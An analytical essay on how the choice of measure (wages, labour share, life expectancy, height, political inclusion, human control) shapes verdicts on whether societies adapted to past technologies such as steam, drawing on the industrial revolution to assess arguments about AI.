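# How to Measure Whether a Society Has Adapted Successfully to a New Technology

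## Why the lesson of past technologies depends on what is measured

Economic historians, demographers and political scientists have long tried to judge how well societies came through large technological changes, such as the spread of farming, the printing press or steam power. They often reach different conclusions about the same change because they measure different things, including income, lifespan, the right to vote, and the fate of states and laws. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because many people who expect societies to cope with AI believe so because societies coped with earlier technologies.

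### The argument from past adaptation

Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, holds that technology makes lives better and that history is a helpful guide to what AI will do. An article in the policy magazine City Journal expects AI to follow steam, radio and the computer in creating far more jobs than existed before and in raising real incomes. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), writes that long-term progress has tended to make lives "longer, freer, and more prosperous". Set out in steps, the argument common to such writing runs:

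1. Societies that met major new technologies in the past adapted to them.
2. AI resembles those technologies in whatever allowed societies to adapt.
3. So societies will probably adapt to AI.

"Adapted" has no settled meaning in the claim that societies adapted to past technologies. In City Journal, it refers to jobs and incomes, while in Ord's sentence it covers three quantities at once. The argument from past technologies to AI works only if the word keeps one meaning throughout. A historian may establish that wages eventually rose after steam, and a reader may conclude that people will keep control of their governments after AI. Wage data support that conclusion only if wages and political power go together, which needs separate evidence. A critic can also deny that AI resembles earlier machines, because they took over particular tasks and AI may take over thinking in general.

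The word "adapted" is loose even for animals. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), tried to define it more precisely. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) rejected the idea that an animal adapts when it responds "correctly" to a stimulus, since "correctly" could only mean "conforming to what the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do". He proposed instead that behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the animal's essential variables within physiological limits. Essential variables are the ones closely tied to survival and to each other. Systolic blood pressure is essential because a man soon dies if his drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, while hair length is not, because he is unharmed if his hair is cut from four inches to one. By this definition, a kitten that walks into a fire has not adapted to fires,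 but an experienced cat has, because it keeps its skin temperature steady by moving nearer when the fire burns low and further off when it burns high.

Applying this definition to societies requires a list of essential variables and a limit for each. Ashby thought that, for an animal, naming the species settles both. An experimenter can find the essential variables by disturbing one variable after another and watching which disturbances fade and which grow until the animal has turned into something very different. Nobody can run that experiment on a society, and people do not agree on what would count as a society's death. They might disagree, for example, about whether a country that tripled its income but lost its parliament had survived. The definition therefore leaves open which variables are essential. Ashby himself considered whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes at Syracuse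 was better adapted than Archimedes. He replied that the question was not easily answered, and he claimed the criterion with confidence only for primitive organisms.

"Adaptation" is also ambiguous because, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *Adaptation* notes, an organism can adapt by changing itself or by changing its surroundings. Societies do both. British workers learned to keep factory hours, and Parliament later shortened those hours. These two kinds of change are not equally reassuring, but people who say that a society "adapted" to the factory may mean either one.

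### Four choices behind every verdict

An outcome variable is the quantity someone chooses, before scoring the cases, to judge success or failure. Defining one means choosing the quantity, the window (the years to judge over), the comparison case (what would have happened otherwise) and the pass mark.

Scholars have argued longest over which quantity to measure. Engerman (1997), in *The Standard of Living Debate in International Perspective*, traced the argument back to a time when population was the accepted measure of progress. David Hume expected, other things equal, to find the most people where happiness and virtue were greatest and institutions wisest, so his dispute with Robert Wallace over whether the ancient or the modern world had been more populous was also about whether mankind had progressed. Hume considered stature and length of life as well, but set them aside because he believed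 they were much the same in all ages. Adam Smith also thought that population grew along with wealth. Thomas Malthus weakened the case for the measure by pointing out that population can outgrow resources, in which case more people means more misery.

Economists later settled on national income per head. Governments began to compile it only in the 1930s, to find out how bad the Depression was, and then used it to plan for war. Income per head can rise even when many people die, just as population can grow even when people get poorer. Engerman cites the historian R. A. Bridbury, who likened the great mortality of the fourteenth century to Marshall Aid, the American money that helped to rebuild Western Europe after 1945, because the survivors in England had fewer rivals for land and work and grew better off. Measured by population, the same years were a catastrophe. Ireland's income per head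 also grew quickly after the famine of the 1840s, which had killed or driven out much of the population. With cases like Ireland in mind, Simon Kuznets, who put national income accounting on a systematic footing, defined economic growth as a sustained rise in both output per head and population.

The lesson also depends on whose outcomes are measured. The Americas probably took more than three centuries to regain the population they had before Columbus, and an economic history of the New World that starts with Native American income in 1491 will look different from one that starts with the settlers' income. Engerman thought that people keep searching for "the one single, unambiguous measure" because they want a plain "good" or "bad", and suspected that no such all-purpose indicator can be found.

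Even with the same measure, the period studied can change whether a technology appears to have helped or harmed people. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* says the industrial revolution greatly improved life spans and living standards in the long run, but was grim for many of the people who lived through its early decades. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the harmful phase lasted close to a hundred years for industrialisation and around ten thousand for agriculture, though these figures are loose. The post also acknowledges that the long-run benefits are real, and that vaccines and sanitation did good almost from the start. A reader who wants to know how AI will affect people now alive needs evidence about outcomes over a few decades, which gains measured over two centuries do not provide.

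The comparison case gets the least attention, perhaps because nobody can observe it. Comparing industrial Britain with an imagined Britain without steam shows how much the country gained from steam, but judging how well it responded requires comparing it with a Britain that had steam and built its sewers a generation sooner. A country might gain enormously from a technology and still handle it badly. The argument from past adaptation is about how well societies handled new technologies, so it needs the second comparison. A before-and-after graph makes neither comparison, and it mixes the technology's effects with those of everything else that changed in the meantime.

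The lesson also depends on how well a society must do to count as having adapted. Ashby's limits only require a variable to stay between a minimum and a maximum, not to improve. "Technology makes lives better" sets a higher standard than "societies coped", which is true of any society that avoids collapse. Writers who move from one claim to the other within a paragraph have changed the standard they are applying.

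### Proxies and targets

Even after all four choices, the quantity someone can measure is often a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for a target that is harder to measure. A proxy can track its target for years and then stop tracking it when somebody acts on the proxy.

A treatment can improve a proxy measure while worsening the outcome that matters, as cardiologists learned in 1989. Mike Lauer's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (NIH, 2018) describes the case. Heart attack survivors with many irregular beats were unusually likely to die suddenly, and certain drugs suppressed those beats. Doctors reasoned that the drugs must prevent deaths and wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions. Many thought it unethical to run a trial in which some patients would go without the drugs. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) went ahead anyway, randomly assigning survivors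 to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch gives the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

Proxies can still be useful. Many drugs that lower blood pressure do prevent strokes, as Lauer notes, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, criticizes doctors for applying the CAST result to kinds of heart disease the trial never covered. But CAST does show that even a strong past correlation may not hold under a new intervention. National income per head has often accompanied long lives and broad voting rights, but that does not show whether it would continue to do so under AI.

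### Five measures, and a loss some of them could miss

The chapters that follow take up five measures.

- Output is what an economy produces. Two related figures show how much of it reaches workers: the real wage, which is pay adjusted for the prices of what workers buy, and the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to pay for work.
- For length of life the usual figure is life expectancy at birth, the average length of life of a newborn who met the death rates of a given year at every age.
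- Political inclusion means the share of people who have a say in government, and how much that say affects what government does.
- Institutional survival is the continuation of a state, law or organisation. It may continue in name, in its rules or in its function, and these need not go together.
- Human control is the ability of people to set collective goals and reliably achieve them. It has no standard statistic.

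Human control is on the list largely because of a hypothesis about AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in running them. They consider the objection that societies have adapted to past technologies, and reply that these systems have served people tolerably well because they depended on people's work and participation. Without that dependence, the systems may stop serving people even as output keeps rising. People might stay well off while their influence shrinks, or they might end up struggling to meet basic needs. The argument rests on reasoning about incentives, since no past technology removed the need for people.

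The journalist Kelsey Piper raises a similar but milder worry, which *Humans Were Never in Control* (Hanania, 2026) quotes and disagrees with. Piper describes a future that some forecasters expect, in which gross domestic product rises a hundredfold and most people still have little to look forward to. Measured by output, that society would easily count as having adapted successfully.

### Why the choice has to come first

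Suppose, for illustration, that a transition has an even chance of passing each of five independent tests. The chance that it fails all five is (½)⁵, or 1/32, so the chance that it passes at least one is 31/32, or about 97%. The chance that it passes all five is also 1/32, or about 3%.

If a technology has an even chance of succeeding on each of five independent measures, someone who picks the measure after seeing the results can report a success 97% of the time. A pessimist can report a failure just as often. In 30 cases out of 32, about 94%, both can quote a true statistic. A stricter standard would require success on all five measures, and even a transition with an 80% chance on each would meet it only about a third of the time.

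Real measures are not independent. Richer societies tend to live longer, for example, and if all five measures rose and fell together, the chance of passing any and the chance of passing all would both be 50%. The true figures presumably lie between 50% and those for independent measures. But people can also pick the time windows and pass marks, which gives them more tests to choose from. Ashby's definition supports the strict standard, since it requires every essential variable to stay within its limits for survival. How strict that is for a society depends on how many of the five measures are essential.

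In the LessWrong post, the author asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations and their near-term impact. ChatGPT listed benefits: more people fed from the same land, memory outside the brain, and cheap, strong tools. The author then asked whether there was a plausible case that each of the same technologies had been net negative for most of the people first affected, and ChatGPT listed disease, forced labour and conquest. The author admits that the second question was leading, but the first was slanted too, though less visibly.

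People who came out ahead are especially likely to choose the measure afterwards, perhaps without noticing. In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, the English historian Herbert Butterfield (1931) described this habit in writers who told British history as the progress of Protestants and Whigs (the party that championed Parliament against the Crown) towards the liberties of the writers' own day. He accused them of a tendency "to praise revolutions provided they have been successful". Their reasoning is circular because they judge the past by the present, leave out events that did not lead to it as unimportant, and then find progress in what remains. The lesson comes from their choice of events, and Butterfield thought their worst fault was presenting it as the voice of history.

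With technology, the selection can be even starker. The survivors of the fourteenth century had higher incomes, and an average of income per head leaves out the dead. Applying Butterfield's argument to technology is an inference, because Butterfield was writing about religion and politics, not statistics, and blamed the convenience of a short cut through complicated events more than self-interest. Butterfield also did not oppose every idea of progress. Haughton, a historian at Cambridge, argues that the target was the kind of fixed conception of progress that one party can use against another.

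A historian of steam already knows roughly how it turned out, so they cannot choose a measure before seeing the results, as the designers of a drug trial can. The nearest substitute is to justify the measure with a reason that would still hold if the cases had turned out the opposite way, and then to keep the quantity, time window, comparison case and threshold for success the same for every transition, including AI. Someone who judges success by income should be ready to call the aftermath of the Black Death a success, because incomes rose, or explain what else they were counting.

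## Output and wages

People who judge a transition by income usually count a long rise in gross domestic product (GDP) per head as success. In Britain, where steam engines and cotton mills first spread, output per head rose, but economic historians still dispute how soon workers shared in the rise. Much of their disagreement comes from using different prices and years.

### What GDP per head includes and leaves out

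GDP is the sum of the value that each producer in a country adds. A baker who buys flour for £1 and sells the bread for £3 adds £2, and the miller and the farmer added the other £1. Statisticians then remove price changes using the GDP deflator, a price index that covers everything the economy produces, and divide by the population.

GDP consists mainly of things people sell. Statisticians add estimates for the food that farmers grow and eat themselves and for the rent that homeowners save, but not for cooking, cleaning and child care at home. Engerman repeats A. C. Pigou's puzzle from 1920 that national income falls if a man marries his housekeeper. Kuznets valued the work of American housewives in 1929 at about a quarter of national income. Leaving this work out also exaggerates the gains from industrialisation. When baking or spinning moves from the home to a factory, GDP rises by more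 than the supply of bread or thread, because statisticians never counted the work done at home.

GDP also leaves out leisure, so when people work more days in the year, it rises with no deduction for the rest they gave up. This may matter a good deal for Britain. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) estimated incomes from payments to workers hired by the year, whereas earlier historians had multiplied day wages by a guess at the number of days worked. They found that the earlier method understates workers' incomes during the industrial revolution, and they argue that an "Industrious Revolution" drove early modern growth. If so, workers earned part of their higher incomes by giving up free time.

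GDP includes the value of coal but doesn't subtract the harm done by its smoke. Pigou noticed that national income doesn't fall when coal mining spoils a landscape. Wages may even be higher in dirty, crowded towns, if employers there have to pay more to attract workers. The economic historian Jeffrey Williamson used this link to put a money value on the unpleasantness of England's industrial towns, estimating how much extra pay went with crowding and with high urban death rates, which the next chapter covers.

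GDP per head is an average, so it can rise even when all the new income goes to a few mill owners. But Engerman expects national accounts to understate long-run growth, because they undervalue new and better goods.

In a 1934 report to Congress, which IPSP (2026) quotes, Kuznets warned that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". According to the United Nations' *Introduction* to the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international rule book for compiling GDP, shared rules have made the figures credible and comparable between countries, and people use them to judge well-being even though the statisticians who compile them routinely advise against it. Another attraction of GDP is that market prices determine how much each good counts, whereas anyone who builds an index from, say, literacy and infant deaths has to choose the weights. Engerman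 observes that such indexes rank countries roughly as income does.

### From output to pay

Since the labour share is the total wage bill divided by total output, it connects what an economy produces with what its workers earn:

average wage = labour share × output per worker

If each worker produces £100 a year and the labour share is 60%, the average wage is £60. Suppose new machines raise output per worker to £150 while the labour share falls to 40%. The average wage is still £60, and the owners of capital and land receive all of the extra £50. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) notes that the gap that opens between productivity and pay is exactly the fall in the labour share.

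Pay can rise even when the labour share falls. In the example, the average wage would have risen to £75 if the share had dropped only to 50%. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the decline in the American labour share accounted for about 16% of the growth in real wages between 1954 and 2019, because the changes that lowered the share raised output per worker enough to more than offset it. They assume competitive markets. When the share falls because firms have gained market power, they expect wages to fall too, since output doesn't rise to compensate. Wages therefore show whether workers gained, but the labour share is also needed to tell whether they gained as much as everyone else.

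The equation is true in money terms, and also after adjusting for inflation if the same price index is used for both wages and output. Historians often use different indexes for the two, with good reason, and the industrial revolution shows how much this choice can affect the results.

### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels wrote that English industrialists "grow rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners", a description the economic historian Robert Allen found insightful in many respects. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) gave that name to the decades when British output per worker grew but real wages barely rose, and reported growth rates for each phase.

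| Years | Output per worker (% a year) | Real wage (% a year) | Yearly return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 | near 10% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 | about 15% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 | passes 20% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 | roughly steady |

Output and wages both rose slowly before 1800. The pause itself lasted from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker rose by about a fifth and the real wage did not change. Wages then began to grow, and after 1860 they grew faster than output. In Allen's figures, the labour share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, recovered by 1900, and slipped again in the last decade before the First World War. Capital's share rose from 20% to over 40% and stayed near that level until 1913.

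Allen explained the pause by a shortage of capital. The new techniques needed mills and machines, and the growing towns needed houses and streets. Employers could not easily use more workers in place of equipment, so capital became scarce and its return rose. Workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6% of GDP in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. Eventually there was enough capital to match the new techniques, and from then on each rise in productivity raised wages too. The population boom had also spread capital over many more workers. When Allen ran the model without the boom, the lag in wages nearly vanished.

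In this account, wages recovered because machines still needed people to work them. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* finds that automation raises wages when AI and workers complement each other, and lowers them in the limiting case where AI can simply replace workers. Using the British recovery as a guide to AI therefore means assuming that AI will not be a close substitute for labour.

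Allen's best-known comparison runs from 1780 to 1840. Output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by 12%. If the same prices lay behind both figures, the equation would give the change in the labour share directly:

1.12 ÷ 1.46 = 0.767

Workers' share of national income would have had to fall by about 23%, for example from 60% to 46%. This is steeper than the fall Allen reports, partly because the 12% rise in real wages comes from an index by the historian Charles Feinstein, which Allen revised. Real wages rose by 18% in Allen's revised index, which would take a 60% share down to about 48%. Either way, a large part of national income would have shifted from workers to the owners of capital in two generations.

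### One pay packet, two price indexes

But as Crafts (2020) pointed out in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, the wage series used the prices of what workers bought, while the output series used the prices of what Britain made. Crafts was also responding to the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, who had taken the 46% and the 12% as a warning about what AI might do.

There are two ways to adjust a money wage for prices. Dividing it by a cost-of-living index gives the real wage. Dividing it by the GDP deflator gives what economists call the product wage, which shows how much of the economy's output the worker's pay is worth. Only the product wage belongs in the equation for the labour share. The real wage needs an extra term:

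real wage = labour share × output per worker × (price of output ÷ price of what workers buy)

The last term is a ratio of two price indexes, and changes in it can make real wages diverge from output even when the labour share is constant.

Crafts had newer estimates of British GDP than Allen, and they can be used to compare output per worker with wages adjusted by either the cost of living or the GDP deflator. With 1770 set at 100, output per worker rose 38% between 1780 and 1840, from 104.0 to 143.9. Wages adjusted for the cost of living rose 21%, from 105.2 to 127.1. Dividing 1.208 by 1.384 gives 0.87, which looks like a 13% fall in the labour share. Wages adjusted with the GDP deflator rose 44%, from 97.0 to 139.8. Dividing 1.441 by 1.384 gives 1.04, a 4% rise in the labour share. The results differ only because of the price index, since both calculations cover the same workers, pay in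 pounds and goods produced.

| Figures for 1780 to 1840 | Wage | Output per worker | Implied change in labour share | A 60% share becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen's comparison | +12% | +46% | −23% | 46% |
| The same, with an error in output that Crafts corrected | +12% | +39% | −19% | 48% |
| Newer data, cost-of-living index | +21% | +38% | −13% | 52% |
| Newer data, GDP deflator | +44% | +38% | +4% | 62% |

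The indexes diverged because Britain exported much of what was getting cheaper. Cotton cloth fell rapidly in price, which pulled down the GDP deflator, but workers' families had to buy other things too. The price of what workers bought rose by about 19% relative to the price of British output over the sixty years. By an index that Crafts cites, a given quantity of British exports also exchanged for 44% fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801. So part of the gain from mechanised spinning presumably went to foreigners who bought cheap British cloth.

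Allen had foreseen the objection. The labour share is one sum of money divided by another, so it can be calculated without a price index. Allen calculated it this way, using a revised version of older national income estimates, and still found a fall from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. The disagreement is therefore also about the size of Britain's money income, on which the evidence has moved towards Crafts's view. In 2019 work reported by Crafts, Allen used contemporary tables of the social classes and put the labour share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846, and 55.1% in 1867. If the share hardly moved, then the shift from labour to capital that Allen's model of the pause explains mostly did not happen.

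Crafts accepted that wages lagged behind output. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 44% and the real wage by 27%, a smaller gap than Frey's. Crafts also found that the profit share rose from 17% of GDP in 1770 to 31% in 1860, while land rents fell from 22% to under 9%. Those who earned profits gained mostly at the expense of landowners.

The labour share can also stay steady while particular workers are ruined. Handloom weavers earned 75 pence a week in 1770. Mechanised spinning gave them cheap yarn and plenty of work, and by 1805 they earned 276 pence. Then the power loom spread, and by 1830 their earnings had fallen back to 75 pence. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Crafts gives these figures alongside the steady average.

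British employers and landlords were probably not taking a growing fraction of what workers made in the period up to 1840, judging by the GDP deflator, which is the right index for that question. But workers' lives did not improve in step with the economy, as measured by the cost-of-living index, which is the right one for living standards. The second finding is the relevant one here because "adaptation" usually refers to how people lived.

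### Judging Britain in 1840 and in 1900

By Allen's figures, output per worker in Britain rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose 12%, or about 0.2% a year. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%, or about 1.3% a year. Over the whole period, output per worker grew 2.8-fold and real wages grew 2.5-fold, so most of the gap had closed by 1900. The choice of end date therefore changes the assessment of how well wages kept up with output, even for the same country and technology.

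Smaller changes to the period measured also affect the results. In Crafts's data, the gap between output per worker and the real wage, measured from 1770, was 17 points in 1840 but 5 points in 1850, because real wages rose more in that decade than in the sixty years before 1830. The labour share rose slightly between 1780 and 1840, from 57% to 59%, but fell slightly if measured from 1770, when it was 61%. Crafts thought that if there was a pause in the labour share, it came in the late eighteenth century and was short and shallow.

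The right starting date is also unclear. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but in 1830 Britain had only about 165,000 horsepower of steam. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870. If the measurement starts in 1830, when steam began to matter, real wages kept up with output almost from the beginning. They grew by 1.01% a year over the next thirty years, while output per worker grew by 0.92%. On this view, the early decades were poor because the new technology had not yet had much effect.

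That makes the period harder for both pessimists and optimists to use as a lesson about AI. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI tokens (the units of text that models process), warns of a second Engels' pause and blames the first on workers' weak bargaining power. Allen's model instead explains the pause by a shortage of capital and includes no bargaining. Crafts thinks it is misguided to look to the industrial revolution for a precedent of traumatic labour-saving shocks, because productivity grew so slowly. But if British society had most of a century to absorb steam, optimists can infer little from its success about how a society would absorb a faster technology.

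More optimistic wage series mostly put the end of the pause earlier. The economic historian Gregory Clark's figures, which appear in the Bank of England's *how does technological progress impact work*, show labourers' real wages at 100 in 1760, 99.8 in 1810 and 141 by 1840. By this measure, Britain was already doing well in 1840, but only after fifty years without a gain. Allen disputes Clark's price index but notes that Clark's series also shows a pause.

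Fifty or sixty years is longer than most working lives. At Allen's growth rates, a labourer who worked from 1800 to 1830 ended with the same real wage he started with, while one who worked from 1860 to 1890 saw his rise by about 60%. Using Crafts's data, the earlier labourer gained about 5%. Had real wages kept pace with output from 1780, they would have been about 15% higher in 1840 by Crafts's figures and 30% higher by Allen's. The raises after 1840 did not make up for this loss to the workers who had borne it, many of whom had died. A handloom weaver who was 25 in 1805 earned little more than a quarter as much in 1830, when he was 50. An average from 1780 to 1900 hides his loss because it includes the gains of people born after he died.

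### What the long rise in incomes establishes

All the wage series discussed here show British workers far better off by the late nineteenth century than their great-grandparents had been, so the optimists' case does not depend on settling these disputes. A 2.5-fold rise in real wages means that a day's pay in 1900 bought as much as two and a half days' pay in 1780. Allen, who named the pause, called the growth that followed the most sustained rise in real wages ever seen.

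Real wages in Britain rose by 12% between 1770 and 1820 even though the population grew by 1.13% a year, whereas the gain after the Black Death came from a fall in population. Crafts cites models in which the older economy could sustain population growth of a little under 0.5% a year without wages falling. In earlier centuries, growth of 1.13% a year would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Workers in 1820, in the middle of what historians call the pause, were therefore nearly 50% better off than they would have been with the same population growth but without the new techniques. After 1860 the population kept growing about as fast, and wages rose faster than before. Britain met Kuznets's stricter definition, which requires growth in both population and output per head.

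In this case, most people also kept a place in the economy, despite fears that machines would leave them without one. New kinds of work appeared as old ones disappeared, and the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. Unlike earlier bursts of invention, which had tended to run out, this one continued. In Crafts's data, output per worker grew more than twice as fast between 1830 and 1860 as between 1770 and 1800.

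Over the long run, some of what GDP omits strengthens the case that the industrial revolution left British workers better off. Working hours eventually fell, so people gained leisure as well as income, and the national accounts undervalue goods that did not exist before. Economists have tried to combine income, leisure and length of life in a single figure (a later chapter describes the method), and over long periods the gains from leisure and longer life are large. Income also pays for other things that people want. *Counting What Counts* (2026), a United Nations expert report on measures beyond GDP, credits growth with helping to lengthen lives and reduce infant deaths by giving governments the means to build health systems and schools. Anyone who argues that British workers ended up worse off has to identify a loss large enough to outweigh all these gains.

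## Length of life and bodily health

Early death is the clearest example of a loss that higher pay may not make up for. Between 1838 and 1844, roughly 17% of children born in a rural part of Devon died before their fifth birthday. In Manchester roughly 44% did, judging by the death rates that Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, took from official reports. A wage series would show a family's move from a Devon village to a better-paid job in Manchester only as a gain. Measures of health can correct this, though they mislead in other ways.

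### How life expectancy works

Demographers calculate life expectancy at birth with a life table. They take the death rates that people of each age met in a given year or decade and apply them to an imaginary group of newborns as it ages, until everyone in it has died. Then they add up all the years the group lived and divide by the number of newborns. A London life table for 1891–1900, in Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse*, has 509,112 boys living 20,865,753 years between them:

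20,865,753 ÷ 509,112 = 41.0 years

Few of those boys would have died at about 41. Deaths in infancy pull the average down a long way, because each one adds almost nothing to the total of years lived. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 newborns die in their first year, after living 0.3 years on average, and the other 800 live to 55 on average:

(200 × 0.3 + 800 × 55) ÷ 1,000 = 44.1 years

Now suppose that only 100 die in infancy and nothing else changes:

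(100 × 0.3 + 900 × 55) ÷ 1,000 = 49.5 years

Life expectancy can rise by more than five years without any adult living longer, if enough more babies survive infancy. Infant deaths were common enough for this in the United States in 1850, when about one baby in five died before its first birthday and life expectancy was 38.3 years, according to a survey of American living standards by the economic historian Richard Steckel.

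Life expectancy also reflects the death rates of a single period, not how long actual people live. A girl born in London in 1895 faced the death rates of the 1890s only as a small child. By the time she was 50, the rates for 50-year-olds had fallen. Similarly, a bad epidemic can sharply cut life expectancy for that year even if most people then alive live as long as they would have without it.

### Deaths in British towns

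The best-known case against the industrial towns is Szreter and Mooney's *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* (1998). They estimated that life expectancy in British towns of more than 100,000 people was only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, improved a little in the 1850s, and did not rise steadily until the 1870s. The table gives their figures for life expectancy at birth in seven towns from 1851 onwards, with Davenport's estimates for 1838–44 in the first row.

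| Period | Birmingham | Bradford | Bristol | Liverpool | Manchester | Newcastle | Sheffield | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1838–44 | 36 | 38 | 33 | 27 | 28 | 35 | 35 | 33 |
| 1850s | 35 | 37 | 35 | 27 | 30 | 34 | 34 | 33 |
| 1860s | 35 | 36 | 36 | 25 | 29 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| 1870s | 37 | 38 | 37 | 28 | 32 | 37 | 35 | 35 |
| 1880s | 39 | 42 | 39 | 29 | 35 | 40 | 38 | 37 |
| 1890s | 38 | 44 | 43 | 30 | 36 | 42 | 39 | 39 |

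Szreter blamed politics for the bad decades. Fast-growing towns had no established administration, and their ratepayers did not want to spend money on water, drains or housing. On this account, industry crowded people together, local government took a generation or more to respond, and death rates fell once it did.

Davenport doubts that the 1830s and 1840s were a low point. Szreter and Mooney's figure for the 1830s came from Glasgow alone, and their figure for the 1840s came from one life table for Liverpool and one for Manchester. The Liverpool table used deaths from a single year, 1841. The Manchester table covered only the inner parts of the district, where 35 people in every 1,000 died each year, and left out the outer parts, where 21 did. The later figures for Manchester covered the whole district, so part of the apparent improvement came from the change in boundary. When Davenport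 used seven years of deaths and the same boundaries throughout, life expectancy in 1838–44 was 27 years in Liverpool instead of 25.7, and 28 in Manchester instead of 25.3. With these revised figures, the average for the seven towns stays at 33 years from 1838 to 1870.

Death rates among young children rose in the countryside as well as in towns. Davenport compared eight English parishes in 1825–37 with the registration districts around them in 1838–44. Of every 1,000 children who reached their first birthday, the number who died before their fifth rose from 76 to 96 on average. In Morchard Bishop, an isolated farming parish in Devon, it rose from 48 to 86. The comparison is rough because the districts were larger than the parishes, but most were about as thinly populated. The average was still 94 in the 1860s and fell only after 1870. Abroad, deaths of small children also rose in Paris and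 Marseilles, in rural Scandinavia, and in Stockholm, whose economy and population hardly grew in the first half of the century. In Quebec, death rates fell while towns grew very fast.

Factories can hardly have been the cause, since the same cause was at work in rural Devon and stagnant Stockholm. Davenport mainly suspects scarlet fever, which seems to have become much more lethal around 1830 and milder again after about 1870. In England and Wales it accounted for 14.8% of deaths between the ages of one and four in the 1860s and 2% in the 1890s. It probably does not explain the whole increase. The average in those eight places rose from 76 to 94, so the extra deaths made up about 19% of the total in the 1860s, which is more than scarlet fever's national share even at its height. Davenport also allows for other causes, including the Irish famine, which drove sick and starving people into Liverpool.

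Szreter and Mooney (2020), in *Scarlet Fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends*, found this "entirely unconvincing". They argue that scarlet fever came too late, because it had no significant recorded effect until the 1840s and was deadliest from the 1850s. In a reply, *Nineteenth-century mortality trends* (2021), Davenport presented new evidence that the disease was already a major killer of children in the late 1830s, in both town and country. She also found no dramatic fall in urban life expectancy, even using Szreter and Mooney's own method. When scarlet fever became deadly is still disputed. The rise in rural mortality is harder to explain away, and it is strong evidence against the claim that industry caused the increase.

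People in industrial towns died younger than people in the countryside, so the growth of towns could hold down national life expectancy even if nowhere became less healthy, as the demographer Robert Woods pointed out. Suppose that 80% of people live in villages, where life expectancy is 41, and 20% live in towns, where it is 30. The national average is 38.8. If life expectancy rises by two years in both places but half the population now lives in towns, the average falls to 37.5. A shift like this may explain why life expectancy in England and Wales barely moved between 1820 and 1870.

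The towns compare well with those of the eighteenth century. In London around 1750, between 300 and 400 of every 1,000 babies died in their first year, compared with about 235 in Liverpool and Manchester in 1838–44. Towns became much healthier during the first decades of industrialisation, partly because inoculation and then vaccination brought smallpox under control. In the century before industrialisation, life expectancy fell to its lowest level in five hundred years of English records, although real wages were fairly high and there were no steam-powered mills.

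Whether Britain coped well depends on how many lives earlier sewers would have saved. *Mortality Decline by Cause in Urban and Rural England and Wales* (Hinde and Harris, 2019) notes that life expectancy in England and Wales rose by about 12 years between the middle of the nineteenth century and 1914. *New Perspectives on the Contribution of Sanitary Investments to Mortality Decline* (Aidt, Davenport and Gray, 2023) observes that health in the cities improved alongside a large increase in spending on water and sanitation. If Szreter and Mooney are right that public health work was the main cause, earlier spending would have saved a great many lives, and Britain coped badly for decades. But sewers do not stop scarlet fever, so if it caused much of the excess deaths, the delay did less harm.

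### What height records

Many populations have no reliable records of deaths, so researchers usually use adult height instead, which they can get from army records and skeletons. *Industrialization and Health in Historical Perspective* (Steckel, 1999) describes height as a record of net nutrition in childhood, which is the food a child eats minus what the body uses for work and fighting disease. A child who eats badly, works long hours in a mill or is often ill has less left over for growing. The damage is greatest in infancy and adolescence, when children grow fastest. Children usually catch up after a short spell of hunger, or keep growing for a few extra years, so a low average height points to long or severe hardship.

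Genes explain much of the difference in height between people within a population, but little of the difference in average height between most populations. In the twentieth-century surveys that Steckel compared, 12-year-olds were about 0.56 centimetres taller for each extra year of life expectancy in their country. Average height also rose with income, but by less at higher incomes, because extra food and medical care stop adding height once a child has enough of both.

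A single disease can shift a whole series of height measurements. Voth and Leunig (1996), in *Did smallpox reduce height?*, studied more than 26,000 boys recruited for the sea by the Marine Society, a London charity, between 1770 and 1873. Recruiting officers had noted which boys had had smallpox, and Voth and Leunig estimated that the disease made survivors at least an inch shorter. They concluded that the end of smallpox explains at least a third of the rise in British heights in this period. Attributing the whole rise to better food would therefore overstate how much workers' diets improved, because part of it came from vaccination. Voth and Leunig add that height and well-being can even move in opposite directions. For example, a treatment that saved smallpox patients without protecting their growth would make a population shorter.

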